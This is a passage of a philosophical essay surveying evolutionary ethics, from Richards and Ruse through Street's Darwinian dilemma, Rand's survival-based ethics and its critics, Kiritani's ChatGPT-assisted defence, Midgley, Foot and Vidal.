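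Richards gave a second argument for the same conclusion in *Justification Through Biological Faith*, his 1986 reply to critics. He suggested that people have evolved to follow rules of moral reasoning as well as rules of logic. One such rule allows them to infer "I ought to do it" from "this action enhances the community good". A woman who sees a child drowning can therefore conclude directly that she ought to try to save it. On this account, her reasoning needs no extra premise, just as an ordinary deduction doesn't need its own rule of logic as a premise.

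### Prediction and obligation

Philosophers including Alan Gewirth, Bart Voorzanger and Patricia Williams criticised the theory between 1986 and 1990. One objection was that the argument confuses two meanings of "ought". "Thunder ought to follow" is a prediction, and if there is no thunder, a meteorologist looks for a mistake in the forecast rather than blaming the storm. Suppose a man walks past the drowning child because he doesn't want to get his shoes wet. If "he ought to save the child" was a prediction, it was wrong, and we should revise our opinion of what human beings are like. His walking past doesn't count against it as a moral judgement, because people can fail to do what they ought to do.

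Gewirth had found it contradictory to call human beings unavoidably moral and admit that they act immorally. Richards replied that Aristotle classified man as a rational animal and could still show that an opponent had reasoned badly. Richards held that calling human beings moral creatures means that evolution has given them the capacity to act morally.

This removes the contradiction but weakens the argument. People have the capacity to learn the violin and to tell lies, but neither capacity creates a duty to use it. To get from capacity to duty, Richards needs line 4, the rule that a thing ought to act in the way that is fundamental to it. He described this as a general rule about using concepts, not a moral precept. The rule seems harmless when applied to a clock, because "a clock ought to keep time" only means that clocks are for keeping time. Applied to people, it becomes a claim about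 how they should live, and someone who doubts that he has any reason to live that way will also doubt the rule.

### Aggression evolved too

The other objection revived T. H. Huxley's point that immoral sentiments evolved too. If selection favoured men who attacked their rivals, then human beings are aggressive by constitution and, by line 4, ought to act aggressively. Gewirth observed that natural selection had produced murderous impulses as well as kinder ones, and objected that a cause that explains both moral and immoral acts explains neither specifically.

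Richards answered that moral and immoral acts have different causes. Moral acts come from altruistic motives that kin and group selection have formed, together with beliefs about what helps the community and an intention to help it. Immoral acts come from other motives with a different evolutionary history. He agreed that evolution had also given people many urges that "look to number one".

That is a good answer to a complaint about explanation, since the body's temperature control can explain both sweating and shivering. But the answer doesn't show why people should act on one set of evolved motives rather than the other when the two conflict. Richards chose the altruistic motives because acting on them is what "moral" means. A thief could accept this definition and still prefer to be successful rather than moral. Prior had made the same objection to defining "good" as "promoting survival".

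Richards thought that philosophers were asking too much of him, because all justification ultimately rests on facts about how people reason and judge. He argued that we accept the basic rules of logic because they agree with the inferences that rational people make, and that we can accept the basic rule of altruism because it agrees with the judgements of moral people. His critic William Hughes objected that no rational person disputes the rules of logic, whereas people dispute moral principles all the time. Richards replied with a 1983 psychological study of scientists who had no training in logic. In the study, 11% failed to recognise as valid the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", and almost 60% failed to recognise the inference from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". Richards concluded that people may need teaching before they recognise principles that selection has disposed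 them to follow.

The study seems to count against Richards. Nobody concluded from it that the second rule is doubtful. The scientists were wrong, and we can show this without asking how many people accept the rule. If rain always makes the street wet, and the street is dry, it cannot have rained, because otherwise the street would be wet. A valid rule of logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. To test Richards's moral rule in the same way, we would already have to know which conclusions about what people ought to do are true.

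### Which community, and what good?

Even readers who accept the derivation may find that it settles few moral questions. Richards gave the example of an Inca priest who sacrifices a virgin every year for the community's sake. The priest is mistaken about the effects, but his motive is good, so on Richards's theory he acts morally. Many people would agree that he is less wicked than a man who kills for fun, but would still say that he ought not to perform the sacrifice.

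Richards could say so too, because the sacrifice doesn't benefit the community. But suppose the ceremony kept rival clans from fighting and so saved twenty lives a year. Under a rule to promote the community's good, the priest would then seem obliged to continue, unless the rule also limited what he may do to one member for the sake of the rest. A utilitarian and a defender of individual rights disagree about whether to accept such a limit, though both are concerned for everyone in the community.

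Richards accepted that his theory wouldn't produce a list of things to do. He compared the evolved concern for others to the syntax of a language, with culture supplying the vocabulary. Two people may disagree about abortion because one counts the fetus as a member of the community and the other doesn't, and under his theory both can be acting from a moral motive. The theory helps explain why they disagree but doesn't help them resolve the dispute.

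The boundaries of the community are a harder problem. Roger Trigg, another critic, doubted that selection could have given people a concern for strangers who will never repay them. Richards answered that our ancestors evolved to recognise kin by similarity and nearness, and that we have since learned through reason and culture that differences of skin colour, religion and nationality are superficial. When a beggar comes to the door, we may reflect and see him as a person like ourselves, and our social instincts then respond.

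This account of how sympathy expands is plausible, but reflection could also shrink sympathy. A man who learns some genetics may notice that the neighbour he has always treated as a brother is not related to him, and stop lending him money. He and the man at the door have both used reason to correct a rough evolved sign of kinship, but only the man at the door has ended up with what Richards calls the moral attitude. Richards has good reasons for preferring the wider community, but they concern the beggar's hopes and needs rather than how group selection worked.

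### Ruse's alternative

The philosopher Michael Ruse agreed with Wilson that evolution was essential to understanding ethics, but he followed Hume in holding that it could not justify any moral principle. He concluded that nothing else could either, and that morality is a set of feelings that evolved by natural selection because our ancestors did better when they cooperated.

Ruse added an explanation of why morality seems to be more than a matter of feeling. If people thought that "cheating is wrong" merely reported a feeling, they would be tempted to ignore it whenever cheating benefited them. Others would soon do the same, and cooperation would collapse. Selection has therefore favoured people who mistake their moral feelings for perceptions of an objective duty. Ruse called morality "a collective illusion of human beings" and claimed that his theory avoids the is–ought gap because he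 doesn't try to justify anything.

Ruse and Richards differ most sharply over the case of the drowning child. Both would jump in, and both would explain the urge by natural selection. Richards thinks this evolutionary history helps to justify the judgement that one ought to jump. Ruse thinks it explains why the judgement feels compelling, and that there is no justification to find.

Wilson endorsed both sorts of theory. Ruse (2009), in *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics*, quotes a 1985 sentence in which he and Wilson describe ethics as an illusion that makes us good cooperators. If that is right, it is hard to see how the survival of the gene pool can be a cardinal value, except in the sense that Wilson cared about it.

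Ruse supported his conclusion with an analogy. After the First World War, many grieving parents visited mediums and believed they had received messages from their dead sons. Grief and hope explain this belief, so we don't need to suppose that the sons were speaking. Ruse argued that selection likewise explains the belief in objective duties, so we don't need to suppose that such duties exist.

The analogy is persuasive partly because most of us already doubted that the dead send messages. But some evolutionary explanations don't undermine the beliefs they explain. Selection gave our ancestors a tendency to believe that a lion was nearby when they saw one, and this tendency was useful because the lions were real. Ruse needs to show that moral beliefs are more like the belief in messages from the dead.

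His view gains some support from the possibility that selection could have produced different consciences. Ruse (2020), in *Building blocks of morality*, revives Darwin's example of people with the conscience of hive-bees. Such people would presumably feel that their duty to get rid of their brothers was as objective as we feel our duty to look after our children is. But Ruse denies that his view makes morality a matter of individual taste, because an unshared morality would be as useless as a private language.

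Ruse has not given readers permission to cheat, though they sometimes worry that he has, since a permission would need a foundation as much as a prohibition does. But if he is right, a clever embezzler who reads him and loses his scruples has made no mistake. Ruse replies that our nature is too strong for us to overcome, and that philosophers who deny that morals are objective still feel guilty when they let a friend down. This is probably true of most people, but it gives the few who can shake off the guilt no reason not to cheat.

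Oliver Curry takes a less drastic position. David Hume also traced morality to sentiment, and Curry argues that evolutionary biology and game theory now explain why humans have the desires for the common good on which Hume relied. He concludes that none of the objections usually called the naturalistic fallacy counts against this view. He is right as long as moral advice is addressed to people who have those desires. Someone who wants his town to flourish has a reason to repair its bridges, and the evolutionary origin of that desire does not weaken the reason. But the advice is based on what people want, not on what selection favours.

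### Kitcher's four projects

By the early 1990s, the phrase "evolutionary ethics" covered so many activities that a person could attack one while defending another. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who had written a long critique of sociobiology, sorted them out in "Four Ways of 'Biologicizing' Ethics" (1994). He distinguished attempts to

1. explain how people came to have moral concepts and make moral judgements;
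2. supply facts which, together with moral principles we already accept, lead to conclusions we had not noticed;
3. settle what moral judgements are and whether any of them are objectively true;
4. discover new fundamental principles of conduct.

Kitcher did not object in principle to using biology to explain moral judgement, but he thought sociobiologists had often done it badly. The explanation may also be complicated. Ayala (2009), in *What the Biological Sciences Can and Cannot Contribute to Ethics*, separates the capacity to judge actions as right or wrong from the norms by which people judge them. According to the Stanford entry, Ayala is among those who regard the capacity as a by-product of general intelligence. For comparison, the ability to read must be a by-product of something, since nobody read until about 5,000 years ago, and biology explains little about the content of books.

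Science can also legitimately supply facts for use with moral principles we already hold, and Moore had allowed evolutionary theory the same modest role. Klenk gives the example of a man who offends people with foul language. Most of us already believe that we shouldn't blame people for what they can't help, so if we learn that the man has Tourette syndrome, we have a reason not to blame him.

Kitcher rejected attempts to derive new fundamental ethical principles from biology. His main example was Wilson's argument about the gene pool, where he found no acceptable way to get from facts about the distribution of DNA to a duty to preserve it. Richards's derivation is another such attempt, though he would have replied that Kitcher was simply assuming Hume's gap between facts and duties.

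Ruse's theory is an attempt to settle whether morality is objective. Kitcher thought Ruse and Wilson's arguments for their answer were inadequate, since a belief may have a biological history and still be true. But settling the question doesn't require deriving an "ought" from an "is", so Hume's gap does not block the attempt. Sharon Street returned to the question in 2006 with a better argument.

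### Street's dilemma

In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value", the American philosopher Street argued against realism about value, the view that some things are good, or that we have reason to do them, independently of what anyone thinks or feels. For a realist, pointless torture would be bad even if everybody approved of it.

She began by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. We tend to think that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return kindness for kindness. People with these beliefs would usually have left more descendants than people who thought that survival counted against an action, or that they should scream at anything purple. Selection could have produced these beliefs indirectly, through more basic tendencies, such as a strong pull towards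 one's offspring, which language and culture later turned into judgements.

Street then asked how this influence relates to the independent truths about value that realists believe in. If a realist says there is no relation, then selection has been pushing our beliefs about value in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if they had ended up near it. Street compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might get there, but there would be no reason to expect it to.

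Careful reflection doesn't easily correct moral beliefs that natural selection has distorted, because people correct each moral belief in the light of others. If selection has distorted all of them, the beliefs people rely on to make corrections are unreliable too.

The realist may instead say that selection led us towards the truth, because ancestors who could recognise what was really valuable did better than those who couldn't. Street argues that this is a scientific hypothesis, and a poor one compared with its rival, which is that judgements about value spread because they got people to respond to their circumstances in ways that led to more offspring, much as a reflex makes someone pull a hand away from a fire. A mother who believes she has reason to feed her baby will feed it, and the baby will be more likely to live. The belief has this effect whether or not an independent fact makes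 it true, so the fact adds nothing to the explanation. The realist would also have to explain how such facts could affect anyone's chances of having children.

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a lion is in the grass, and an alert scout reports one 90% of the time when it is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. If the scout reports a lion, the probability that there is one rises to 90%. A nervous scout, by contrast, reports a lion 90% of the time whether or not one is there, so the report leaves the probability at 50%. Street in effect claims that our moral intuitions, unlike our beliefs about lions, are like the nervous scout's reports, because selection would have given us the same intuitions whatever the moral facts were.

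Street's argument is stronger than the one Sidgwick answered in 1876, which relied only on the fact that moral beliefs have a history. Hers relies on a particular history, in which the truth of the beliefs plays no part. She gives up realism but doesn't conclude, as Ruse does, that morality is an illusion. She holds that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's own evaluative attitudes and what follows from them. Selection influenced those attitudes, but it doesn't set the standard for what is valuable. On Street's view, a woman who on reflection cares more about astronomy than about having grandchildren is not making a mistake.

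### How a realist can reply

A realist can question how far selection's influence extends. The ability to reason probably spread because it helped our ancestors find food and outwit rivals, yet people have since used it to discover quarks, and knowing about quarks would not have helped anyone reproduce in the Stone Age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that some moral beliefs may have a similar origin. Perhaps people came to believe that slavery is wrong because they grasped that all human beings have equal dignity, and came to care about suffering abroad because they grasped that pointless suffering is bad wherever it happens. If so, people hold these beliefs partly because the beliefs are true.

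The reply is most convincing where moral beliefs depart from what selection would favour. Hamilton's rule doesn't predict that people would think a distant stranger's pain as bad as a cousin's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest who gave his life in a concentration camp to save a fellow prisoner. A biologist can answer that the feelings which moved him evolved in small bands where most people were relatives or friends, and that strangers now arouse them too. That may explain his sympathy, but it is less clear that it explains why others, on reflection, judge that he was right.

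Street can still question the premises from which moral reasoning starts. Natural selection could easily have shaped premises such as "suffering is bad", and moral reasoners have no equivalent of the experiments that physicists used to correct the evolved expectation that heavy things fall faster. Making their beliefs more consistent does not necessarily correct these premises, because a man who cares only about his own clan can be consistent.

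Other realists, such as the Israeli philosopher David Enoch, accept that selection shaped our moral starting points but try to show that this did not make our moral beliefs unreliable. Enoch (2010) argues that survival, or whatever else selection tended to promote, is at least somewhat good. Selection made our ancestors value things that promote survival. If survival is good, many of those things are worth valuing, so our beliefs roughly match the truth even though the truth did not cause them. The match is not a coincidence, because the fact that these things promote survival explains both why we came to value them and why they are worth valuing.

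The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a belief about value to show that our beliefs about value are reliable. Realists answer that nobody can defend eyesight without relying on things that people have seen, and that we don't usually count this against eyesight. The two cases differ, however, because Darwin's hive-bee people could use Enoch's defence too. They would say that killing one's brothers is good, that selection had made them think so, and that their consciences were therefore reliable. A realist has to say that they would be wrong and we are right, and can offer them only reasons that they would reject. He may think that anyone who disagrees with someone else about fundamentals is in this position, but Street thinks that it gives him good reason to doubt his own side.

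Neither side of this dispute supports adopting survival as a value because evolution favours it. Enoch's reply assumes that survival is good rather than trying to prove it from biology. If Street's argument against the realist is right, the belief that we have reason to do whatever helps us survive is among the first we should doubt, because selection would have given it to us whether or not it was true.

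## Whether survival can be the purpose of life, 1961–2012

Enoch's reply to Street assumed only that survival is at least somewhat good. Other writers have claimed that survival is the purpose of life, and one can defend this claim in three ways. The first is that nothing could have value without living things, so life must be the value that all others serve. The second is that natural selection gives organs functions, such as pumping blood for the heart, so whole human beings must have a function too. The third is that survival is worth having for its own sake.

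### Rand's argument from value to life

The best-known argument from value to life comes from the Russian-born American novelist Ayn Rand, who called her philosophy Objectivism. In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), a lecture at the University of Wisconsin, she asked why people need values at all. She defined a value as whatever someone acts to gain or keep, and argued roughly as follows:

1. Something can be a value only to a being that pursues goals and can succeed or fail.
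2. Only living things face the basic alternative of existing or not existing. A broken stone is still matter, but an organism that stops sustaining itself dies.
3. Therefore only living things can have values.
4. A chain of means must lead to something that is an end in itself, or none of the means would have a point.
5. For each living thing, that end is its own life.
6. Therefore whatever furthers its life is good for it, and whatever threatens its life is bad for it.

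Rand thought that this closed Hume's gap. "The fact that a living entity is, determines what it ought to do," she wrote.

To support the third line, Rand imagined an immortal, indestructible robot that moves about but that nothing can affect. She said it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. Harry Binswanger, a philosopher who agreed with her, developed the example in a 1977 letter that the blog Check Your Premises has published. He argued that if the robot gathered stones into piles, nothing would make the piles its goal and its footprints a mere side effect. That is doubtful, because one could scatter the stones, smooth out the footprints and see whether the robot restored the piles or the footprints. But even a robot that always rebuilt its piles might have nothing at stake in them, which was Rand's main point.

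A more serious weakness is that Rand's example removes feeling along with mortality, since a robot that nothing can affect cannot feel anything. To find out which of the two matters, we can imagine an immortal being that can feel pain. It would have a good reason to avoid a thousand years of toothache, even though the toothache could never kill it. This suggests that things can go well or badly for a being whose survival is never in question.

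Rand also held that every function of an organism, from an amoeba's feeding to the circulation of human blood, serves to maintain that organism's life, and that plants and animals cannot act for their own destruction. But natural selection often produces organisms that act this way, such as Pacific salmon, which stop eating on their way upriver, spawn and die. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, Moen (2012) accepts that life is roughly the biological goal of organisms' actions, but only if "life" includes reproduction. Rand made each individual's own life its ultimate value, whereas selection favours an individual's survival only so far as it leads to descendants.

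### Conditions and values

The American philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Rand in a 1971 article, "On the Randian Argument". According to Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile step-by-step account of the article, he argued that even if only living things can have values, it does not follow that life is a value. The inference needs another premise, perhaps that having values is valuable and so is whatever makes this possible.

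Nozick tested this premise with the example of a cure for cancer. People value the cure only because cancer exists, so cancer makes one of their values possible, and the premise implies that cancer is valuable. Rand's defender could restrict the premise to whatever is necessary for all values, which would exclude cancer. But Rand believed that only a destructible being could have values, so the restricted premise implies that being destructible is valuable, which is an odd result for a theory on which people should preserve their lives.

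Some Objectivists reply that Nozick misread the argument. Khawaja, in *Comments on Tara Smith's Viable Values*, denies that Rand's central point was that only the living can value things. Binswanger, in his letter, says her point is that we can identify something as a value only by relating it to an organism's needs. He argues that a man who calls music valuable because he wants it is reasoning in a circle, since he wants it because he has already judged it valuable. Binswanger adds that nobody has "spare time" for things unrelated to survival, since any pursuit that takes more life than it gives is harmful.

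This makes the theory stricter but no more convincing. Moen points out that a hedonist has to value his life too, because he must be alive to feel pleasure, but that he can do so without making it his ultimate value. Likewise, a mountaineer has to be alive to climb, but it doesn't follow that she should climb only if it helps her stay alive. She may accept a slightly shorter life expectancy for the sake of climbing. Huemer objects in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* that Rand's first premise begs the question against people who believe that some things are good absolutely, not just good for someone. Moore, for example, thought a beautiful world would be good even if nobody ever saw it.

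### The choice to live

Rand said that a person must hold his life as a value "by choice". Binswanger explained that this choice comes before morality, so we cannot say that anyone ought to make it. All the theory's instructions are conditional: you must eat if you want to survive, and you must work if you want to eat.

If so, Rand has not derived an "ought" from an "is". O'Neil (1983), in *Ayn Rand and the Is-Ought Problem*, observes that such a conditional instruction only describes an effective means. If a man wants to survive but refuses to eat, we are surprised or think him irrational, but we don't feel moral outrage. Rand could instead command people to survive, but people can disobey that command, so it needs a reason. O'Neil argues that the reason would be either a more basic command or an appeal to something the person wants. So either the bridge premise from "is" to "ought" is still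 missing, or the person's own wish to live supplies it.

Moen cites the case of suicide terrorists, who have not chosen to live. It is hard to believe that this frees them from the obligation not to kill other people.

Rand's standard was "man's survival qua man", meaning the survival of a rational being over a whole lifetime, not survival by any means. She claimed that thieves and dictators, who live off people who produce things, succeed only briefly before destroying themselves, and she cited any criminal or dictatorship as evidence. But Stalin died of a stroke at 74 after more than twenty years in power. Nozick had also asked why someone who could live as a parasite for a whole lifetime should not do so. A defender may answer that Stalin did not live as a human being should. That is surely right, but it judges him by a view of how people ought to live. By the standard of survival, he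 did better than most of his victims could. Sidgwick had found the same ambiguity in Darwin's definition of the general good.

### How a heart can be defective

Rand assumed that parts of the body have goals. Later philosophers explained how an organ could have a purpose although nobody designed it. This is difficult because organs have many effects, and not all of them are purposes. A heart makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but its purpose is to pump blood.

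The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a solution in his article "Functions" (1973). He argued that a thing's function is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, since animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring. Hearts also make noise, but the noise did not help to preserve them, so making it is not their function. In this sense, a trait's evolutionary function is the effect that explains why selection preserved the trait.

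Wright's formula counts some effects as functions when they are not. In 1976 Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks poisonous gas and knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but that is not its function. Ruth Millikan's theory, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), avoids this result by requiring the right kind of ancestry, which the leak lacks. A heart has the function of pumping because it descends from earlier hearts whose pumping helped them to be reproduced.

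Ancestry also explains how an organ can fail at its function. A heart too malformed from birth to pump is still for pumping, because that is what its ancestors did. A function can also be something that rarely happens. Fertilising eggs explains why there are sperm, even though nearly all sperm fail to do it. Biology thus provides an objective standard by which a heart can be defective.

Whether this standard gives anyone a reason to act is a separate question. A surgeon has a reason to repair the baby's heart, but only because the baby will otherwise suffer and die. A tapeworm's hooks are for gripping the gut, and a tapeworm with blunt hooks is defective in the same sense, yet nobody has a reason to sharpen them. A woman who has herself sterilised stops her body from doing something that selection preserved it for, and she may have excellent reasons. "Supposed to" here refers only to what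 certain ancestors did and what resulted, and doesn't imply a duty. Richards had the same trouble moving from what human beings are to what they ought to do.

### Kiritani on the meaning of life

Osamu Kiritani, of Tokyo Women's Medical University, made this move in a 2012 paper. He restated and defended it in *Re: Teleology and the Meaning of Life* (2024). His argument runs:

1. A thing is supposed to do F if its doing F contributed to the existence of something else, which in turn contributed to the existence of the first thing.
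2. The survival and reproduction of individuals contributed to the replication of genes, which in turn contributed to the survival and reproduction of individuals.
3. Therefore individuals are supposed to survive and reproduce.
4. Therefore the meaning of life is survival and reproduction.

By the same reasoning, Kiritani holds that hearts are supposed to pump blood, genes to replicate and groups to survive.

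The first line applies to things that nobody should want to help. A tumour, for example, releases chemicals that make blood vessels grow and feed it. By Kiritani's definition the tumour is supposed to do this, but the patient has no reason to cooperate. The conclusion also does not follow from the third line, because the third line describes a causal history and the conclusion is about what makes life meaningful.

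Kiritani defended his 2012 paper by giving its text to ChatGPT with the prompt "argue against", then using the same prompt on the objections it produced. He said he agreed with the resulting defences, and explained that he used this method so as "not to be subjective or personal". When reviewers raised their own objections, he answered most of them the same way.

One reviewer, the philosopher Clark Glymour, argued that a life has meaning only for people, including the person who lives it, and that natural processes are not "supposed" to do anything in the moral sense. Newton had no children, and Glymour doubted that anyone thinks this made his life meaningless. He also claimed that Hitler had three children and that their number is not what his life meant to millions. Hitler is not known to have had any, but the same argument could be made about Stalin, who had three. Kiritani endorsed the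 reply that reproduction has a kind of meaning in nature, namely "the perpetuation of a species", and that many people find it deeply meaningful to raise children. But perpetuating a species is an effect of reproduction, and the meaning people find in raising children is consistent with Glymour's view that meaning depends on people.

Another reviewer, Zaher Alajlani, objected that if Kiritani is right, nobody who cannot or does not have children can have a meaningful life. Kiritani replied that survival and reproduction are biologically fundamental, but that people can also find meaning in friendship, creative work or service to society, and that the two perspectives can coexist. They can coexist only if "the meaning of life" in Kiritani's conclusion means evolutionary function. Joseph Pitt complained that Kiritani had oversimplified, and that it is up to people to find meaning because no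 scientific theory has to contain it. Kiritani replied by praising simple principles for their success in science, but that success does not show that a simple theory of evolution is also a theory of what makes life meaningful.

Kiritani also endorsed the defence that everything else people care about, such as knowledge and relationships, depends on survival. Nozick had answered this argument in 1971. Musicians have to eat, but that does not make food the purpose of music. The borrowed defences also contradict the theory they are meant to support. Kiritani says in his summary that altruism conflicts with the meaning of life, but he accepted the reply that altruism supports it by serving survival.

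The most sympathetic reviewer, Inman Harvey, found the phrase "the meaning of life" hopelessly unclear and suggested that the argument was really about motivation. Every organism alive today descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce. Harvey thinks this justifies attributing to each organism a basic motive to survive, from which other motives follow, such as seeking food and escaping danger. This claim is more modest than Kiritani's but still goes too far, because the ancestors may have left descendants by wanting food, warmth and sex, without wanting to survive or reproduce as such.

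### What the butterfly wants

The British philosopher Mary Midgley thought that writers on evolution often confused what animals want with what their behaviour achieves. In *The Mythology of Selfishness*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, she discussed a newspaper article about the purple emperor, a butterfly that feeds on carrion and dung. The journalist had written that the males were probably replacing sodium and other chemicals lost in mating, rather than following their tastes. Midgley mocked this explanation by imagining a conscientious butterfly holding its proboscis and taking its medicine. She argued that the butterfly's own purpose concerns what it wants to do, while the effect on survival is an evolutionary function it knows nothing about.

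A person's motive can be completely different from its evolutionary function. A couple who use contraception want sex but not children, although selection preserved the desire for sex because it led to children. Their motive is as real as that function and is not a disguised form of it.

Midgley (2009), in *Purpose, Meaning & Darwinism*, illustrated this confusion with imaginary scientists from Alpha Centauri who are puzzled by human music and decide that it cheers people up, perhaps by forming bonds between them. They then explain laughter, flower-arranging and football in the same way. If these explanations told us the point of each activity, any of them could replace any other, and an orchestra could play football instead. The scientists may have found a cause, but they have not found out what makes music worth doing. Midgley thought that to understand this, one has to look at music's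 place in the lives of the people who make it.

Midgley was less careful about the word "purpose". She applied it to both seeds pushing round paving stones and foxes struggling out of traps. Peter Ellway, a reader, objected in Philosophy Now's *Letters* that purposes require some sort of mind, and that an acorn's growth is only directed towards a result. That seems right, but the distinction between wanting and function doesn't depend on the acorn example. Another reader, Les Reid, warned against inferring that the universe has a purpose because some of its inhabitants do, since it also contains currencies but has no currency of its own.

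Grey (1987), in *Evolution and the Meaning of Life*, argues that the course of evolution has no purpose, although the organisms it produces pursue many. He distinguishes two meanings of "Why are we here?" If the question is about causes, biology provides the same sort of answer for human beings as for whales and starfish. There is no such answer about purposes, because nothing put us here for a reason. Biology limits which lives can satisfy us, but we can choose among them.

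Even if evolution had a purpose, that might not make survival the purpose of life. Grey cites Kurt Baier's view that a life lived only to serve someone else's purpose would be degrading, even if the purpose were God's. Living for the sake of one's genes, which have no awareness, would hardly be better.

### The circular-purpose objection

Midgley (2011), in *Why The Idea Of Purpose Won't Go Away*, accused biologists of bringing back the purposes they officially reject. She argued that they explain every feature of human life by its tendency to help individuals reproduce, and so treat life as a process whose aim is to perpetuate itself. "But that aim is empty because it is circular," she wrote. The tautology charge, by contrast, concerns the statement that the fittest survive.

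We can test whether survival can be the purpose of life by asking what a heart is for. It pumps blood, which carries oxygen round the body and keeps the animal alive. In evolutionary terms, staying alive matters because it allows the animal to breed, which produces more animals with hearts. If we ask what those hearts are for, we get the same answers again.

This is a sound causal explanation. A vixen's heart kept her alive until she had cubs, and the cubs inherited the genes for making such a heart. Her heart therefore helps explain theirs, and no heart has to explain its own existence. Biologists who use "function" as Wright or Millikan does are giving explanations of this kind and need not suppose that life has any aim. Midgley's objection therefore doesn't refute them, though it may apply to some of their more overstated popular books.

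The objection succeeds against anyone who offers the same chain as a justification. Members of a club that does nothing except recruit new members could explain in detail how it grew to 10,000 people. But if a newcomer asked what the club was for, they could only tell him that he would be able to recruit others. Similarly, saying that living things will produce more living things doesn't explain why it is good that there are any.

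A defender of survival can avoid the circularity by making a different claim, that survival is good in itself and not for the sake of breeding or anything else. Moen explains why some claim of this kind seems unavoidable. People want prosperity for the sake of food and clothes, and these for the sake of health. If everything were valuable only because of something further, nothing would have value, so the chain has to end somewhere, as Aristotle argued, and whatever it ends in must be valuable in itself.

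This is the best reply to Midgley, because happiness serves no further purpose either. A man who takes medicine may say that he wants to be well, and that he wants to be well so that he can enjoy his life. He will have nothing to add if we ask what the enjoyment is for, yet few people would call his aim empty. If the lack of a further purpose were enough to make survival an empty aim, happiness would be empty too.

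Suppose a woman learns that after an accident she could spend either a week or fifty years unconscious before she dies, with no chance of waking and no effect on anyone else. Few people in her position would care much about getting the fifty years. But an afternoon's swimming on the last day of someone's life seems worth having, even though it doesn't prolong that life. These reactions suggest that people value survival mostly for what it allows them to do and feel.

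They do not prove it, because some people coherently believe that human life is sacred even in a permanent coma. But natural selection does not support that belief, since a person who will never wake or have another child has no further reproductive success to gain. The comparison also does not show that happiness is the only final end. Nozick himself later imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and he thought most would refuse to spend their lives in it, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them.

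Moen concludes that happiness is the ultimate purpose of valuing, while life is the proper standard for reasoning about what to do. He suggests that Rand may have meant this too, since she called happiness the purpose of ethics but denied that it could be the standard. Spencer had made a similar distinction, and both views face the difficulty that further life may bring nothing but pain.

### Foot's natural goodness

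The English philosopher Philippa Foot tried to base values on the nature of living things without making either survival or pleasure the ultimate end. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she began with statements about how a species lives, such as that oaks have deep roots or that wolves hunt in packs. These statements describe what members of the species need in order to live in their characteristic way, rather than giving statistics. An individual that lacks what it needs is defective. An oak with shallow roots, for example, may fall over. According to Ho's *Survival is the Ultimate End* (2017), Foot recognised three ends for every living thing: development, self-maintenance and reproduction. A feature that plays no part in the life of the species sets no standard. Foot supposed that the blue patch on a blue tit's head might be such a feature, in which case a bird without one would not be defective.

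Foot's norms cover more than an animal's own survival. She considered a wolf defective if it eats with the pack but never joins the hunt, even if it runs fewer risks and outlives the others. She thought that human beings depend on one another in more complicated ways, and that they need honesty and justice much as wolves need cooperation. She borrowed an example from Kropotkin's memoirs, in which the explorer Mikluko-Maklay had promised a servant never to photograph him. One day the man fell asleep, and Maklay was badly tempted, since the servant would never have known, but he kept his promise. Foot argued that breaking it would have been wrong, even if it had done no harm, because human life goes badly when people cannot trust each other's word.

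Foot separated these norms from evolutionary functions. Whether a trait is an adaptation depends on the history of the species, whereas her norms concern what the trait does in the lives of its members. A strong craving for sugar may have helped our ancestors when ripe fruit was scarce, but a person who lacks it today is not a defective human being. A capacity for arithmetic can be important to human life even if it arose as a by-product of selection for other traits.

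This gives Foot a better account of childlessness than Kiritani's. She regarded the inability to have children as a defect, as it is in other animals, but denied that choosing not to have them is necessarily defective, because human beings have other goods and a person may reasonably give up family life for demanding work.

It is hard to decide which parts of a species' way of life set standards. A male lion that took over a pride and spared the unrelated cubs would seem defective. If jealousy and war turned out to be just as typical of human beings, a peaceful person might seem defective too. Foot could answer that human beings act for reasons, and that a person who ignores the needs of others is reasoning badly. This is plausible, but it relies on a claim about what counts as a good reason, which no description of lions, wolves or human habits could establish.

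Ho objects that species norms do not explain what is good for an individual. He imagines a rabbit, Mrs Muff, who grows wings and can find food much faster. The wings violate the norms for rabbits, yet they are good for her. Ho concludes that we first see what benefits individuals and only then set the norms to fit. From this and other arguments, he infers that a living thing's only ultimate end is its own survival as an individual. In his view, raising young or helping others is part of that end only if it promotes the creature's own survival.

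The rabbit example is a problem for Foot, but it does little to support Ho's own view, since Mrs Muff's wings might be just as welcome if they helped her feed her young. Ho also argues that dying can never be right for an organism, because only living things can have ends, so an end that led to death would conflict with the source of all ends. This repeats the inference that Nozick criticised in Rand. A salmon must be alive to have any ends, but it does not follow that staying alive is its only end, and a salmon that stayed in the sea to live a little longer would leave no young.

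## Evolution as a source of values, 2013–2026

Rand and Ho took an individual's own life as the ultimate end, and Wilson gave a similar place to the human gene pool. In *The Beginning and the End*, a doctoral thesis from Brussels, Vidal (2013) observed that anyone who calls survival the highest value has to say what should survive and for how long. He answered that the evolutionary process itself should survive forever.

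### Vidal and the levels of selection

Vidal wanted to avoid Spencer's mistakes. He quotes Spencer's passage about society excreting its weaker members and calls the step from nature to policy a "bad naturalistic fallacy". He contrasts it with a "good" one, the argument that we should promote biodiversity because human beings need it. He thinks nobody would challenge this argument, so the issue is how to commit the fallacy rather than whether we can avoid it.

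But this resembles Wilson's argument for protecting wild species, and people accept it because they already want humanity to survive. With that aim as a premise, the argument is not fallacious.

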